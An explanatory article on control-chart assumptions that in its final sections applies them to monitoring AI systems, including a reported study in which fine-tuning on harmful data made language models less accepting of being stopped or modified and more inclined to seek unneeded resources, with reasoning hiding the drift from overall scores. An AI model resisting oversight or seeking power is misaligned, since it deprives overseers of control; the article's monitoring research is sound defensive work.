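In *Discussion*, a 2006 comment on charts in medicine, Steiner suggests using control charts when the aim is to notice a change quickly. A chart suits a surgeon whose skill may decline with age, or a health department that watches sales of stomach medicine for signs of an outbreak. It is much less suitable for a hospital with a steady but excessive rate of infections, because the causes are always present and waiting for a signal wastes time. For infections from catheters, Steiner recommends examining every case in detail and looking for what the cases have in common.

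## What does a control chart assume, and how much do the assumptions matter?

The figure of one false alarm in every 370 points holds only if the process is stable, its measurements are independent, and they follow a bell curve. Few real processes meet all three conditions. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about how much this matters, and about what kind of tool a control chart is.

### Is a control chart a hypothesis test?

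A hypothesis test starts from a claim, for example that a coin is fair. The tester works out how often a fair coin would give results at least as lopsided as the ones observed, and rejects the claim if that frequency is below a level chosen in advance. A control chart looks much like a series of these tests. The claim is that the process has not changed, and each new point is another test of it. With three-sigma limits, each test has a 0.27 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the claim.

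The engineer Joseph Juran, the statistician Geoffrey Vining, and Box and Kramer saw charting as repeated testing of this kind. Deming, Nelson and Wheeler denied it.

*Shewhart and the Probability Approach* (Wheeler and Neave, 2015) traces the testing view to the statistician E. S. Pearson. In 1935 Pearson tried to make Shewhart's methods more exact, and argued that the limits would work as intended only if the data were normally distributed. Wheeler and Neave consider this circular, because nobody can say what distribution a process follows until it has been predictable for a long time, and people need the chart to learn whether it is predictable. They also think Pearson's approach misses the chart's purpose. Shewhart wanted to help people improve a process that was not yet in control, but a test with a fixed error rate is an alarm for a process that somebody already considers satisfactory.

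Deming went further in *Out of the Crisis*, in a passage that Wheeler and Neave quote. He accepted that the limits have a basis in probability theory, but he thought it wrong to state any probability for a false alarm or a missed signal, because no real process is "steady, unwavering".

Shewhart took a middle position in his 1939 book. He considered the theory of hypothesis testing very important as background. But its exact error rates depend on the assumption that the data are a random sample, and someone charting a factory process still has to find out whether they are. He applied his own figure of three needless searches in 1,000 samples only to a process that was already in control and whose plotted statistic was normally distributed.

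In 2000, Woodall proposed a resolution that divides the work in a similar way. Exploring a baseline requires few assumptions, because the chart only has to show which points deserve a closer look, while relying on a particular false alarm rate during monitoring requires many. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall still take this view in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (2024). They consider the normal distribution inappropriate for a first look at the baseline, but sometimes useful as an approximation for predicting how a chart will perform in monitoring. Wheeler and Neave object that, if Deming is right, no process ever fully reaches the monitoring stage.

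Steiner and MacKay called the question unimportant because neither answer changes what people do. That is roughly true for someone with a single chart, who will draw the same limits either way. But a factory with a thousand charts needs to know whether to expect three false alarms a day or a hundred, and that depends on how well its processes meet the assumptions.

### Is any process steady enough?

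Deming's claim that no process is steady is hard to reconcile with his advice to leave a stable process alone, which would never apply if no process were stable. It is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the worker who stencilled dials could not improve because the weekly counts were in statistical control.

He presumably meant that no process is perfectly stable. In that case the error rates are inexact but can still be useful. Suppose the bakery's true average sometimes strays from 800 grams by a fifth of sigma, or 1 gram. One limit is then 2.8 sigma away and the other 3.2, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.27 to 0.32 percent. If the average strays by half a sigma, the rate reaches 0.64 percent. The baker can reasonably expect fewer than ten false alarms per thousand loaves, though not exactly 2.7.

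Deming had been more hopeful in 1939, when he edited Shewhart's lectures for publication. In his foreword, he called statistical calculations an illusion until a process reaches a state of control, but he also reported that people could usually remove the causes of the larger variations.

*Hazardous Ideas About Charts for Individual Values* (Wheeler 2026) also uses calculated probabilities, defending the individuals chart partly by comparing it with a chart of averages. Given ten readings after a two-sigma shift, the individuals chart with an extra run rule has a 97.3 percent chance of a signal, and a chart that plots the same readings as two averages of five has a 99.1 percent chance. Both figures assume normally distributed data. Wheeler and Neave allow such comparisons between tools but deny that they can justify using a tool in practice, so their disagreement with Woodall is mostly about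 how far to rely on the calculated probabilities.

How stable a process appears also depends on what people measure. In an example from Steiner and MacKay, a manager who looks at weekly scrap rates sees a very stable machining process, while an operator who measures five parts an hour sees chaos. The assumptions therefore need to hold only for the numbers on the chart, not for every detail of the process.

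### A baseline from a single process

The limits describe future output only if the baseline comes from the process that people intend to monitor. This is harder to ensure when sensors collect the data automatically. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a project that monitored a machine's vibration. The sensor also recorded periods of maintenance and energy saving, so the analysts had to pick out the readings from normal operation. In another project, which used sensors to look for signs of fatigue in the way workers walked, the analysts had to discard everything recorded while the workers were not walking.

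Regular cycles also break the assumption of a constant average. If a factory's quality is worse every Monday, JMP's experts advise finding out why. But health departments can't remove the winter peak of a contagious disease, so they often forecast the number of cases and chart the difference between the forecast and the actual count.

Passing the chart's test does not prove that the baseline is stable, as Shewhart's first eight insulation measurements showed. The record may happen to cover a period with no assignable cause.

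### What dependence does to the limits

The usual calculation treats each measurement as a constant average plus an independent random error. Zhang notes in *Statistical Process Monitoring for Autocorrelated Data* that this is often untrue in industry. Temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant change slowly compared with how often instruments record them, so each reading resembles the last. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* adds that factories making separate parts now face the same problem, because automatic equipment measures the parts often enough to reveal the dependence between readings.

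The effect on an individuals chart is easy to calculate. Suppose each measurement keeps a fraction φ of the previous deviation from the average μ and adds a new random error:

x(k) − μ = φ × (x(k−1) − μ) + e(k).

If φ is 0.5, a loaf that is 10 grams too heavy will be followed by one that is, on average, 5 grams too heavy. Here φ is also the correlation between neighbouring measurements. If their true standard deviation is σ, the difference between two neighbours has the same variance as in the funnel calculation,

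2σ²(1 − φ).

The average moving range is therefore 1.128σ√(1 − φ), and dividing it by 1.128 gives

estimated sigma = σ√(1 − φ).

If φ is 0.5, the baker would estimate sigma as 3.5 grams instead of 5 and set the limits at 789.4 and 810.6 grams. The table shows the effect for a normally distributed process that has not changed, with a baseline long enough to make other errors negligible.

| Correlation φ | True distance of the limits from the average | Points outside the limits |
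|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.67 sigma | 0.02% |
| 0 | 3.00 sigma | 0.27% |
| 0.3 | 2.51 sigma | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.12 sigma | 3.4% |
| 0.7 | 1.64 sigma | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.34 sigma | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 sigma | 34% |

The points outside the limits will tend to come in bunches, because a high value is likely to be followed by another. Three in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of a change than three independent points would be.

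Maragah and Woodall found the same pattern when they simulated small samples in *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*. Positive correlation between neighbouring observations increased false alarms, while negative correlation could make the limits so wide that the chart missed significant shifts.

Negative correlation arises when high values tend to follow low ones, as they do when someone overcorrects. When the baker cancels every miss, the weights of neighbouring loaves have a correlation of −0.5. The corrections raise the true standard deviation from 5 grams to 7.1, but the moving ranges put it at 8.7. The limits widen to 774 and 826 grams, so a baker who had always worked this way would see unusually few loaves outside them, even though the corrections were making the weights vary more.

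### How much correlation is too much?

Wheeler rejects the idea that measurements must be independent. In *Myths About Shewhart's Charts*, he points out that all production data show some autocorrelation, and that Shewhart charted autocorrelated data early in his 1931 book. SAS's *Strategies for Handling Autocorrelation* reports Wheeler's 1991 view that autocorrelation degrades the limits only when the correlation reaches about 0.8. Wheeler put the threshold at 0.7 in a 1995 book.

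By the calculation above, a correlation of 0.7 puts one point in ten outside the limits even when the process hasn't changed. A plant with hourly readings would get two or three of these false alarms a day. Even a correlation of 0.3 gives more than four times the usual number.

Wheeler might reply that many of these are not false alarms. In a 2010 comment on the Quality Digest website, he wrote that autocorrelation is another way of learning that a process is changing. For example, the pharmacy pump's 12 readings have a correlation of 0.57 between neighbours, but only because the pump slipped out of adjustment after the ninth day. Anyone who treated this correlation as a permanent feature of the pump would overlook the fault.

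So the right threshold depends on whether anyone can remove the cause of the correlation. If the loaves resemble their neighbours because the dough is badly mixed, a signal may lead to better mixing. But if a chemical plant draws its raw material from a large tank, the concentration will always change slowly, and searching for a cause each time it crosses a limit wastes effort. A threshold of 0.7 may be reasonable for a first look at a baseline, but it is far too high if the plant intends to investigate every signal and can't remove the correlation.

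People must also estimate the correlation from limited data. *Autocorrelated Data* (Wheeler, 2017) explains the idea with ten viscosity measurements from a distillation column. The correlation across the nine pairs of neighbours is about −0.07, which is close to zero, but with ten measurements the random error in this estimate is typically about 0.3. With 25 it is still about 0.2, so a baseline of that length can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from none.

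Practitioners often get control limits wrong. Alwan and Roberts (1995), in *The Problem of Misplaced Control Limits*, examined 235 applications of quality control, including two data sets that leading statisticians had published. They concluded that violations of the charts' assumptions were "the rule rather than the exception". If experts' examples have misplaced limits, ordinary users probably do no better. But a violation can be too small to matter, so this finding does not show how many of the charts led to wrong decisions.

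### Removing the dependence

The best solution is to remove the source of the correlation, for example by mixing the dough more thoroughly. This makes the chart easier to read and may also make the product more uniform.

Measuring less often also helps. In the model above, measurements m steps apart have a correlation of φ to the power m. If readings a minute apart have a correlation of 0.9, readings 20 minutes apart have a correlation of only 0.12, and ordinary limits work nearly as intended. But a sudden fault may then go unnoticed for up to 20 minutes. Averaging readings over longer periods can also reduce the correlation, but Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that too much averaging loses information.

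Engineers in the process industries often adjust the process instead. As the funnel calculation showed, a partial correction reduces the variance whenever neighbouring errors are correlated. SAS describes this approach as the opposite extreme from Wheeler's view, because it exploits autocorrelation. Adjustment suits a plant whose engineers know why the process wanders, cannot stop it from wandering and have a cheap way to correct it.

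If none of these is practical, users can chart the errors in a forecast.

### Charting forecast errors

Alwan and Roberts proposed this method in 1988. The analyst fits a model to the baseline and uses it to predict each measurement from the ones before. In the model above, the forecast is

μ + φ × (x(k−1) − μ),

and the forecast error is e(k). These errors are independent, so the analyst can plot them on an ordinary chart. Alwan and Roberts called this the special-cause chart. They also plotted the forecasts themselves on a common-cause chart, which shows where the process is heading.

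SAS applies the method to 100 measurements from a chemical process. On an ordinary individuals chart, the limits seem too tight and the chart gives too many false signals. After SAS fits a model in which each measurement depends on the one before, a chart of the model's forecast errors shows a process in control.

Zwetsloot and colleagues advise splitting the baseline in two when using this method. The analyst fits the model to the first part, uses it to forecast the second, and calculates the limits from the forecast errors. A model usually fits the data used to build it better than it predicts new data, so limits based on the first part alone would tend to be too narrow.

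Forecasting has a serious drawback, because the forecast adapts to a change. Suppose the average suddenly rises by D. The first forecast knows nothing about this, so the error is D higher than usual. But the second forecast uses a measurement that already includes the rise, and predicts that a fraction φ of it will continue. From then on, the errors are higher by only

D − φD = (1 − φ)D.

With φ at 0.5, the chart has a 24 percent chance of detecting a two-sigma shift at the first point and only about a 3 percent chance at each later one. The average delay is 24 points, compared with 6.3 for the same shift in independent data. With φ at 0.9, the average delay is 11 points, but the actual delay is usually much shorter or much longer. The chart detects the shift at the first point 94 percent of the time. If it misses, the next signal takes about 170 points on average, because the later errors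 are only slightly higher than usual.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With φ at −0.5, the later errors are 1.5 times the shift, and the average delay is about two points. *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes* also found shorter delays for negatively correlated data, in a somewhat more general model.

A CUSUM or EWMA chart of the forecast errors would accumulate the small, lasting increase that a Shewhart chart misses. SAS mentions both charts as options.

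Another version draws the forecast as a moving centre line, with limits on either side. When SAS fits an EWMA forecast to the same chemical data, the newest measurement gets 85 percent of the weight and the limits lie about 11.6 units from the forecast. Again no signal appears. But a centre line that follows the process so closely will also follow a slow drift. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* (1995) found that adding a test called a tracking signal helps such a chart detect shifts.

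### How many readings make a baseline?

Even if a process is stable and its measurements are independent, 25 single readings give a rougher estimate of sigma than 25 small groups do. About one time in ten, the estimate from single readings is at least 24 percent too low, which puts the limits at 2.3 sigma or less and causes a false alarm every 42 points or fewer on average. About as often, it is at least 22 percent too high, which puts the limits at 3.7 sigma or more. The chart then takes an average of 21 points or more to detect a two-sigma shift, instead of the 6.3 it would take with limits at 3 sigma.

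The estimate improves slowly with more data. Reducing its typical error to 5 percent takes about 320 readings, or most of a year for a baker who weighs one loaf a day. Even then, if the estimate is 5 percent too low, the chart gives a false alarm about every 230 points instead of every 370. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform as the textbooks calculate.

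A longer baseline also gives the process more time to change. Over 320 days the bakery might change its flour supplier, its oven or its staff, and the extra data would then come from several processes. Measuring more often would avoid this, but it tends to increase autocorrelation. Most users can reasonably start with 20 or 30 readings, treat the first limits as provisional and recalculate them as more data from the same stable process arrive.

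### Output that does not follow a bell curve

Wheeler argues that a control chart needs neither a long baseline nor normally distributed data, and he offers an experiment as evidence. He dropped beads through a board of pins that usually produces a bell curve, but blocked it so that no bead could land below position 8. In a trial of 1,041 beads, the distribution was lopsided, extending about one standard deviation below the average and three above it.

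Wheeler then made ten individuals charts, each from 25 new beads. One of these 250 points fell outside the limits. When he moved the funnel by two sigma and added ten points to each chart, all ten charts gave a signal, and 23 of the 100 new points fell outside the limits. He concluded that anyone who investigated every point outside the limits would be right 23 times out of 24.

The experiment shows that a chart can work well with moderately skewed data and a short baseline. The false alarm rate is less certain, because one false alarm in 250 points is compatible with a true rate as high as 2 percent. The share of signals that were real, 23 out of 24, depends on how often the process changes. Wheeler had shifted the funnel for 100 of the 350 points. If only one point in a hundred came from a changed process, the same chart would produce about 23 real signals and 40 false ones in 10,000 points.

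More strongly skewed data cause more trouble. Suppose calls to a helpline last 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few very long ones. The average moving range for such data is also 10 minutes, which puts the upper limit at

10 + 2.66 × 10 = 36.6 minutes.

About 2.6 percent of calls will exceed the upper limit even if nothing has changed, almost ten times the rate for a bell curve. The lower limit is below zero, so no call can be short enough to give a signal. If the average call fell to 5 minutes, fewer than one call in 1,000 would exceed the upper limit, so the change would make the chart signal less often.

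Wheeler and Neave say that three-sigma limits filter out more than 98 percent of the ordinary variation for almost any realistic distribution. That is about right even for the helpline, if the true sigma is known. Their critics mainly question how much the figure matters. If 2 percent of points are false alarms, a team with one weekly chart will get one a year, but a company with a thousand daily charts will get 20 a day.

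For skewed data, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting the limits at suitable percentiles of the distribution. For the helpline, an upper limit that only 0.135 percent of calls exceed would be 66 minutes. This limit nearly eliminates false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. If the average call doubled to 20 minutes, about 4 percent of calls would exceed it, compared with 16 percent for the limit of 36.6 minutes. The helpline would also need far more than 25 calls to estimate such an extreme percentile, unless it was sure the distribution was exponential.

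Some users instead transform the data, for example by taking roots, to make them look more like a bell curve. JMP's experts think this is often a bad idea, especially for a baseline. A transformation that pulls in the long tail also pulls in the unusual values the user is looking for. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a popular transformation for exponential data made it exceptionally hard to detect a fall in the average. When the data are gaps between failures, a fall in the average is the change people most want to catch.

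*Variables Control Charts*, from the statistics program Minitab, treats normality as one of several things to check, along with stability, the amount of data and correlation. Normality is probably the least urgent of these if the data are only moderately skewed. In the examples above, strongly skewed data raised the false alarm rate to 2.6 percent, while a correlation of 0.7 raised it to 10 percent. A p-chart does not require normal measurements, but its limits are too narrow if the true proportion varies from day to day.

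### An instrument that stays the same

The measurements on a control chart depend on both the process and the measuring instrument, so a change in either can cause a signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore recommend testing the instrument before collecting a baseline.

A steady but imprecise instrument also makes the chart slower to detect a shift. If the scale's random error is as large as the real variation between loaves, the variances add and sigma on the chart is 41 percent too high. A shift of one loaf sigma then appears on the chart as only 0.71 sigma, and the average delay before a signal rises from 44 points to 91. The baker could reduce the problem by weighing each loaf several times and plotting the average.

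If the baker buys a better scale but keeps the old limits, the chart will be slow to detect small shifts. The old limits include the old scale's errors. If the new scale has almost no random error, those limits are 4.2 sigma from the average, where sigma now measures only the variation between loaves. A one-sigma shift would then take about 1,700 loaves to give a signal, so the baker needs a new baseline after replacing the scale, even though the bread is the same.

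To tell a change in the scale from a change in the bread, the baker could weigh an 800-gram reference weight every morning and chart the results, as hospital laboratories do with a control sample.

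## How can AI behaviour be measured so that it can be charted?

Unlike a loaf's weight, a chatbot's reply is not a number, so it must be scored before it can be charted. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, as a problem of statistical process control. The model answers one request after another. If its operator scores each exchange for some property, such as whether the answer was correct or whether the model refused, the scores form a series like the bakery's weights.

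In symbols, exchange t consists of a prompt P(t), a response R(t) and any feedback U(t) from the user or from other software. A scoring rule g turns them into a number,

S(t) = g(P(t), R(t), U(t)),

which may also depend on earlier exchanges. The operator then charts these scores, for example with a CUSUM. After a signal, the remedy might be human review of the answers, or switching off one feature, depending on the cause.

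Xie's article is a proposal and contains no data. The proposal's success would depend mostly on the scoring rule. A chart of refusals, for example, will not show that a model has started to invent references. The score can also change for several reasons. Refusals may rise because the model changed, because users began asking for different things, or because the documents the system looks up were replaced.

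### Charts for prediction models

Engineers looked for drift in AI systems well before chatbots. Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, gets worse when spammers change their wording. Researchers call this concept drift, meaning that the relation between the input and the right answer has changed.

Hospitals now have prediction models with the same problem, and researchers have tried control charts on them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that warns of low blood pressure. Some of its errors are common-cause variation, because blood pressure is partly unpredictable. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the old patterns no longer hold, and the extra errors have a special cause. The hospital can count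 the errors because each patient's later blood pressure shows whether the warning was right. When the outcome is death or a second cancer, the hospital may have to wait years to check a prediction.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) charts a different property, calibration, by applying a CUSUM to the gap between predicted and observed rates. Calibration means that if a model gives many patients a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent of them should have the event.

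A hospital that can't wait for outcomes can chart the model's output instead. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) charted the share of breast scans that a model classified as negative. When this share shifted abruptly by 1.5 sigma, a CUSUM detected the change in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. But the share of negative scans also changes if the hospital starts to see healthier patients, so a signal does not show that the model has got worse.

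*KAISEN* (2026) tested several CUSUM thresholds on risk models for 16 diseases, with an artificial shift in each of 48 runs. The lowest threshold caught 41 of the shifts and gave 59 false alarms, while the highest caught 38 and gave 11. The highest threshold seems better overall, but all 11 of its false alarms came from three runs, so a hospital using one of those three charts would have had many more false alarms than average.

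*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tried CUSUM charts, risk-adjusted for patients' age and sex, on two commercial chest X-ray systems in Britain. The researchers simulated deployment by running the systems on old X-rays. The outputs stayed stable for most findings. At one of two sites, the staff who read the X-rays increasingly agreed with the AI over three months, which the researchers think may reflect growing deference to it. If so, a falling rate of human corrections could be mistaken for an improving model. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

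These results are encouraging, but they come from artificial shifts and old records, so they provide little evidence of how charts perform in routine use. Routine monitoring also seems to be rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

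### Probe sets and live traffic

The operator of a language model can score live traffic, which is the conversations users have with the model, or a probe set, which is a fixed set of test questions that the operator puts to the model repeatedly. The hospital laboratory has a similar choice between charting patients' blood sugar and charting a control sample.

A probe set holds the questions constant, so if the answers change, the operator can look for the cause in the model, its settings or the scoring. But it covers only the behaviour those questions test. Live traffic includes whatever users do, so it changes when their behaviour changes. For example, a tutoring service will get harder mathematics questions in exam season, and its error rate may rise even though the model is the same.

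One way to tell these apart is to monitor the questions as well as the answers. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They sort the baseline texts into clusters, then track the share of new texts in each. About six to ten clusters were enough in their tests, and embeddings from language models detected changes better than the older Word2Vec method. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of monitoring. If the tutoring service's clusters shift towards mathematics in the same week as its error rate rises, the exam season is a likely explanation.

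### Why the p-chart fails in opposite directions

Many scores are pass or fail. The p-chart is designed for such data, but its formula works only if every item has the same, constant chance of failing. Probe sets and live traffic violate that assumption in different ways.

Suppose an operator puts the same 1,000 questions to a model every day. The model always fails 40 of them, fails another 20 half the time and always passes the other 940. It therefore fails 50 questions on average, or 5 percent. The p-chart's binomial formula gives

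sigma = √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9 failures.

The 980 questions with a certain result add nothing to the daily variation. Only the other 20 do, and each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, so the true figure is

sigma = √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 failures.

The p-chart's limits are 29.3 and 70.7 failures, but the unchanged model always fails between 40 and 60 questions. If the model begins to fail 15 questions every time that it used to pass, the average rises to 65 failures, yet the chart signals only about once in 170 days. With limits based on the true sigma, at 43.3 and 56.7, the chart would almost certainly signal on the first day.

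Live traffic usually errs the other way. Suppose a company scores 100,000 conversations a day, and 5 percent fail on average. The binomial sigma is √(0.05 × 0.95/100,000), or 0.07 percentage points, so the limits are 4.8 and 5.2 percent. These would be correct if each day's conversations were a random draw from one unchanging pool. But weekday users differ from weekend users, and a news event can fill a day with unusual questions. If the underlying rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of half a point, the daily figure has a sigma of

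√(0.5² + 0.07²) = 0.50 points.

The limits are then only about 0.4 sigma from the average, so the chart signals on about two days in three even though nothing lasting has changed.

Statisticians call excess variation of this kind overdispersion, and the probe set's deficient variation underdispersion. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, explains a correction that works for both. The user first expresses each day's proportion p(i) as a number of binomial sigmas from the average proportion p:

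z(i) = (p(i) − p)/σ(i), where σ(i) = √(p(1 − p)/n(i)).

If the binomial formula were right, these z values would have a standard deviation of 1. The usual chart takes that for granted, but Laney measures it, using the average moving range of the z values divided by 1.128, as on an individuals chart. The result is a correction factor, σz, and the new limits are

p ± 3 × σ(i) × σz.

This is the p′-chart, pronounced "p prime". The table applies it to the two examples.

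| | Probe set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Average failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Binomial sigma (points) | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| True sigma (points) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary p-chart limits | 2.9% to 7.1% | 4.8% to 5.2% |
| Correction factor σz | 0.32 | 7.3 |
| Corrected limits | 4.3% to 5.7% | 3.5% to 6.5% |

Factors this large occur in practice. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, another chapter of the online textbook for health services, uses 20 weeks of records from emergency departments in England's National Health Service, with about 280,000 attendances a week. Staff saw 95.3 percent of patients within four hours. The ordinary limits are only about 0.12 percentage points either side of this average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. The correction factor of about 10.7 widens the limits enough to include all 20 weeks.

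According to Laney, Western Electric's staff knew about overdispersion in the 1950s and handled it with an individuals chart. That still works for a probe set of constant size, because the individuals chart then has the same limits as a p′-chart. The p′-chart is useful when the number of conversations changes from day to day. Anhøj and colleagues found that their I′-chart, which adjusts an individuals chart for changing sample sizes, gives the same limits as the p′-chart for proportions.

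The correction counts day-to-day variation as part of the process, even where someone could remove it. If weekends account for most of the half-point variation, separate charts for weekdays and weekends would have narrower limits and detect changes sooner. The factor is also calculated from moving ranges, so it will be too small if the failure rate wanders slowly, as with any autocorrelated process.

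Scoring more conversations therefore hardly helps. Scoring 10,000 a day instead of 100,000 would raise sigma only from 0.50 to 0.55 percentage points, so the company could score a tenth of its traffic with little loss of precision. A lasting rise in the failure rate from 5 to 5.5 percent means 500 more failures a day across all the traffic. But because this is only a one-sigma shift, a Shewhart chart takes 44 days on average to detect it, and a CUSUM chart takes about ten.

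### How much do repeated answers differ?

The 20 uncertain questions in the probe set reflect the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model builds a reply by choosing one word or part of a word at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model should always take its most probable choice and so give the same reply every time.

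*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measures how repeatable two small models are by giving them each prompt 20 or 30 times and dividing the number of different replies by the number of runs. At a temperature of zero, the ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which ran on a local machine. A model that always gave the same reply would score between 0.03 and 0.05, which is one reply divided by 30 or 20 runs, so llama3.1-8b was close to repeatable. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every reply was different.

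These figures exaggerate the problem for anyone charting results. Nicholson counted any change of wording, so "the answer is 12" and "it is 12" would be different replies, although both would pass. The measure can also miss important changes, such as an added "not" that reverses the meaning but barely alters the wording. Nicholson also excluded refusals, which an operator might particularly want to track.

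For tasks with several possible answers, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest running a prompt many times, grouping replies that mean the same thing and recording the share of each. Suppose a model recommends album A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Later the shares are 50, 30 and 20. One measure of the change, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

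½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10.

This distance is never negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. Even if nothing had changed, 100 runs would give an average distance of about 0.05 from the true shares. An operator who charts the distance therefore needs to set the centre line from repeated baseline runs rather than at zero. Garcia-Lorite and Merino start a new session for every run to keep the replies independent, but they point out that nobody can verify independence through a commercial provider's interface.

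*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of which brands language models recommend, divides the variation in their answers into parts due to random sampling, the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, and changes in the model over time. Using a probe set with fixed wording on one model removes the variation due to wording and choice of model. Repeating the questions reduces the sampling noise, which makes changes over time easier to see. In the example above, averaging four runs of all 1,000 questions would halve sigma from 2.2 failures to 1.1.

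The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats. A correction withdrew those numbers after some of the results turned out to come from synthetic data, and it advises a pilot study instead. A pilot study is better anyway, because the noise varies so much between tasks. Five repeats were more than enough for comparing 250 different questions but far too few for comparing five wordings of one question.

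### A drift test with known doses

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to find out how small a change such a test can detect. "Disposition" means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being switched off. Kaplan compares the test to a laboratory scale, which people check against itself and against known weights before they trust it.

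Kaplan tested two small models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. Thirty questions tested for what Kaplan calls self-interest, by checking whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task did not need. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. A further 35 prompts were harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model, the classifier, judged whether each reply was "aligned", meaning that it declined, accepted or refused as it should.

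To measure the test's noise, Kaplan had every version of the models answer every question twice under the same conditions, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. Across 40 versions, the two aligned rates for self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level.

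The known weights were different amounts of harmful training data. Kaplan fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small set of examples) using 6,000 medical questions with answers, with a different share of the answers subtly harmful in each version. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. This was necessary because training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

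Most of the noise came from the models, and the classifier accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision considerably, but a better classifier would have made little difference. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test at the 5 percent level would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

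A weekly test at the 5 percent level would give a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, so a weekly chart needs wider limits and can reliably detect only somewhat larger changes. With three-sigma limits, a drift must be 3.84 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of producing a signal at the first comparison, which raises the detectable drift from 3.2 points to 4.4. Readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so limits based only on repeats from one server could be too narrow.

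#### What an overall score missed

In a preliminary run, Kaplan covered seven kinds of behaviour with 47 questions. After fully harmful training, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score for acceptance of oversight by about 16.

A change in one of seven categories moves their average by only a seventh as much. But the preliminary figures probably exaggerate how much the average hid, because Kaplan saw the results before picking the two categories with the clearest changes. With new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points and acceptance of oversight by only about 3, which is too small to be sure of. The fall in self-interest is still large, yet it would have lowered an overall score by less than 2 points.

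An operator can avoid the dilution by keeping a separate chart for each category. Seven independent charts with three-sigma limits together give a false alarm about once in 53 rounds of testing, or about once a year if the tests are weekly.

#### Drift that reasoning hid

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the version trained on correct advice did.

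| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model looked unaffected until harmful answers made up about 90 percent of its training data, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as that share rose. Llama, which has no reasoning mode, also showed clear drift, falling 19 points when the share was 75 percent.

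Kaplan also measured activity inside Qwen along a direction associated with power-seeking. At the 75 percent dose, this activity had moved 71 percent of the way to its value after fully harmful training. The training had therefore changed the model, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers. These internal measurements were sensitive but hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice moved them about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

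At the 75 percent dose, only about 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, meaningless filler of the same length cut it from 23 points to 15, although this result is less certain. The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2 percent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests either that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again.

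The reasoning setting is therefore part of the process being charted. An operator who tested Qwen only with reasoning on would have seen a stable chart up to the 75 percent dose. If a customer then switched reasoning off to save money, the drift would appear at once, with no further change to the model. Kaplan recommends testing both ways, which in practice means keeping two charts.

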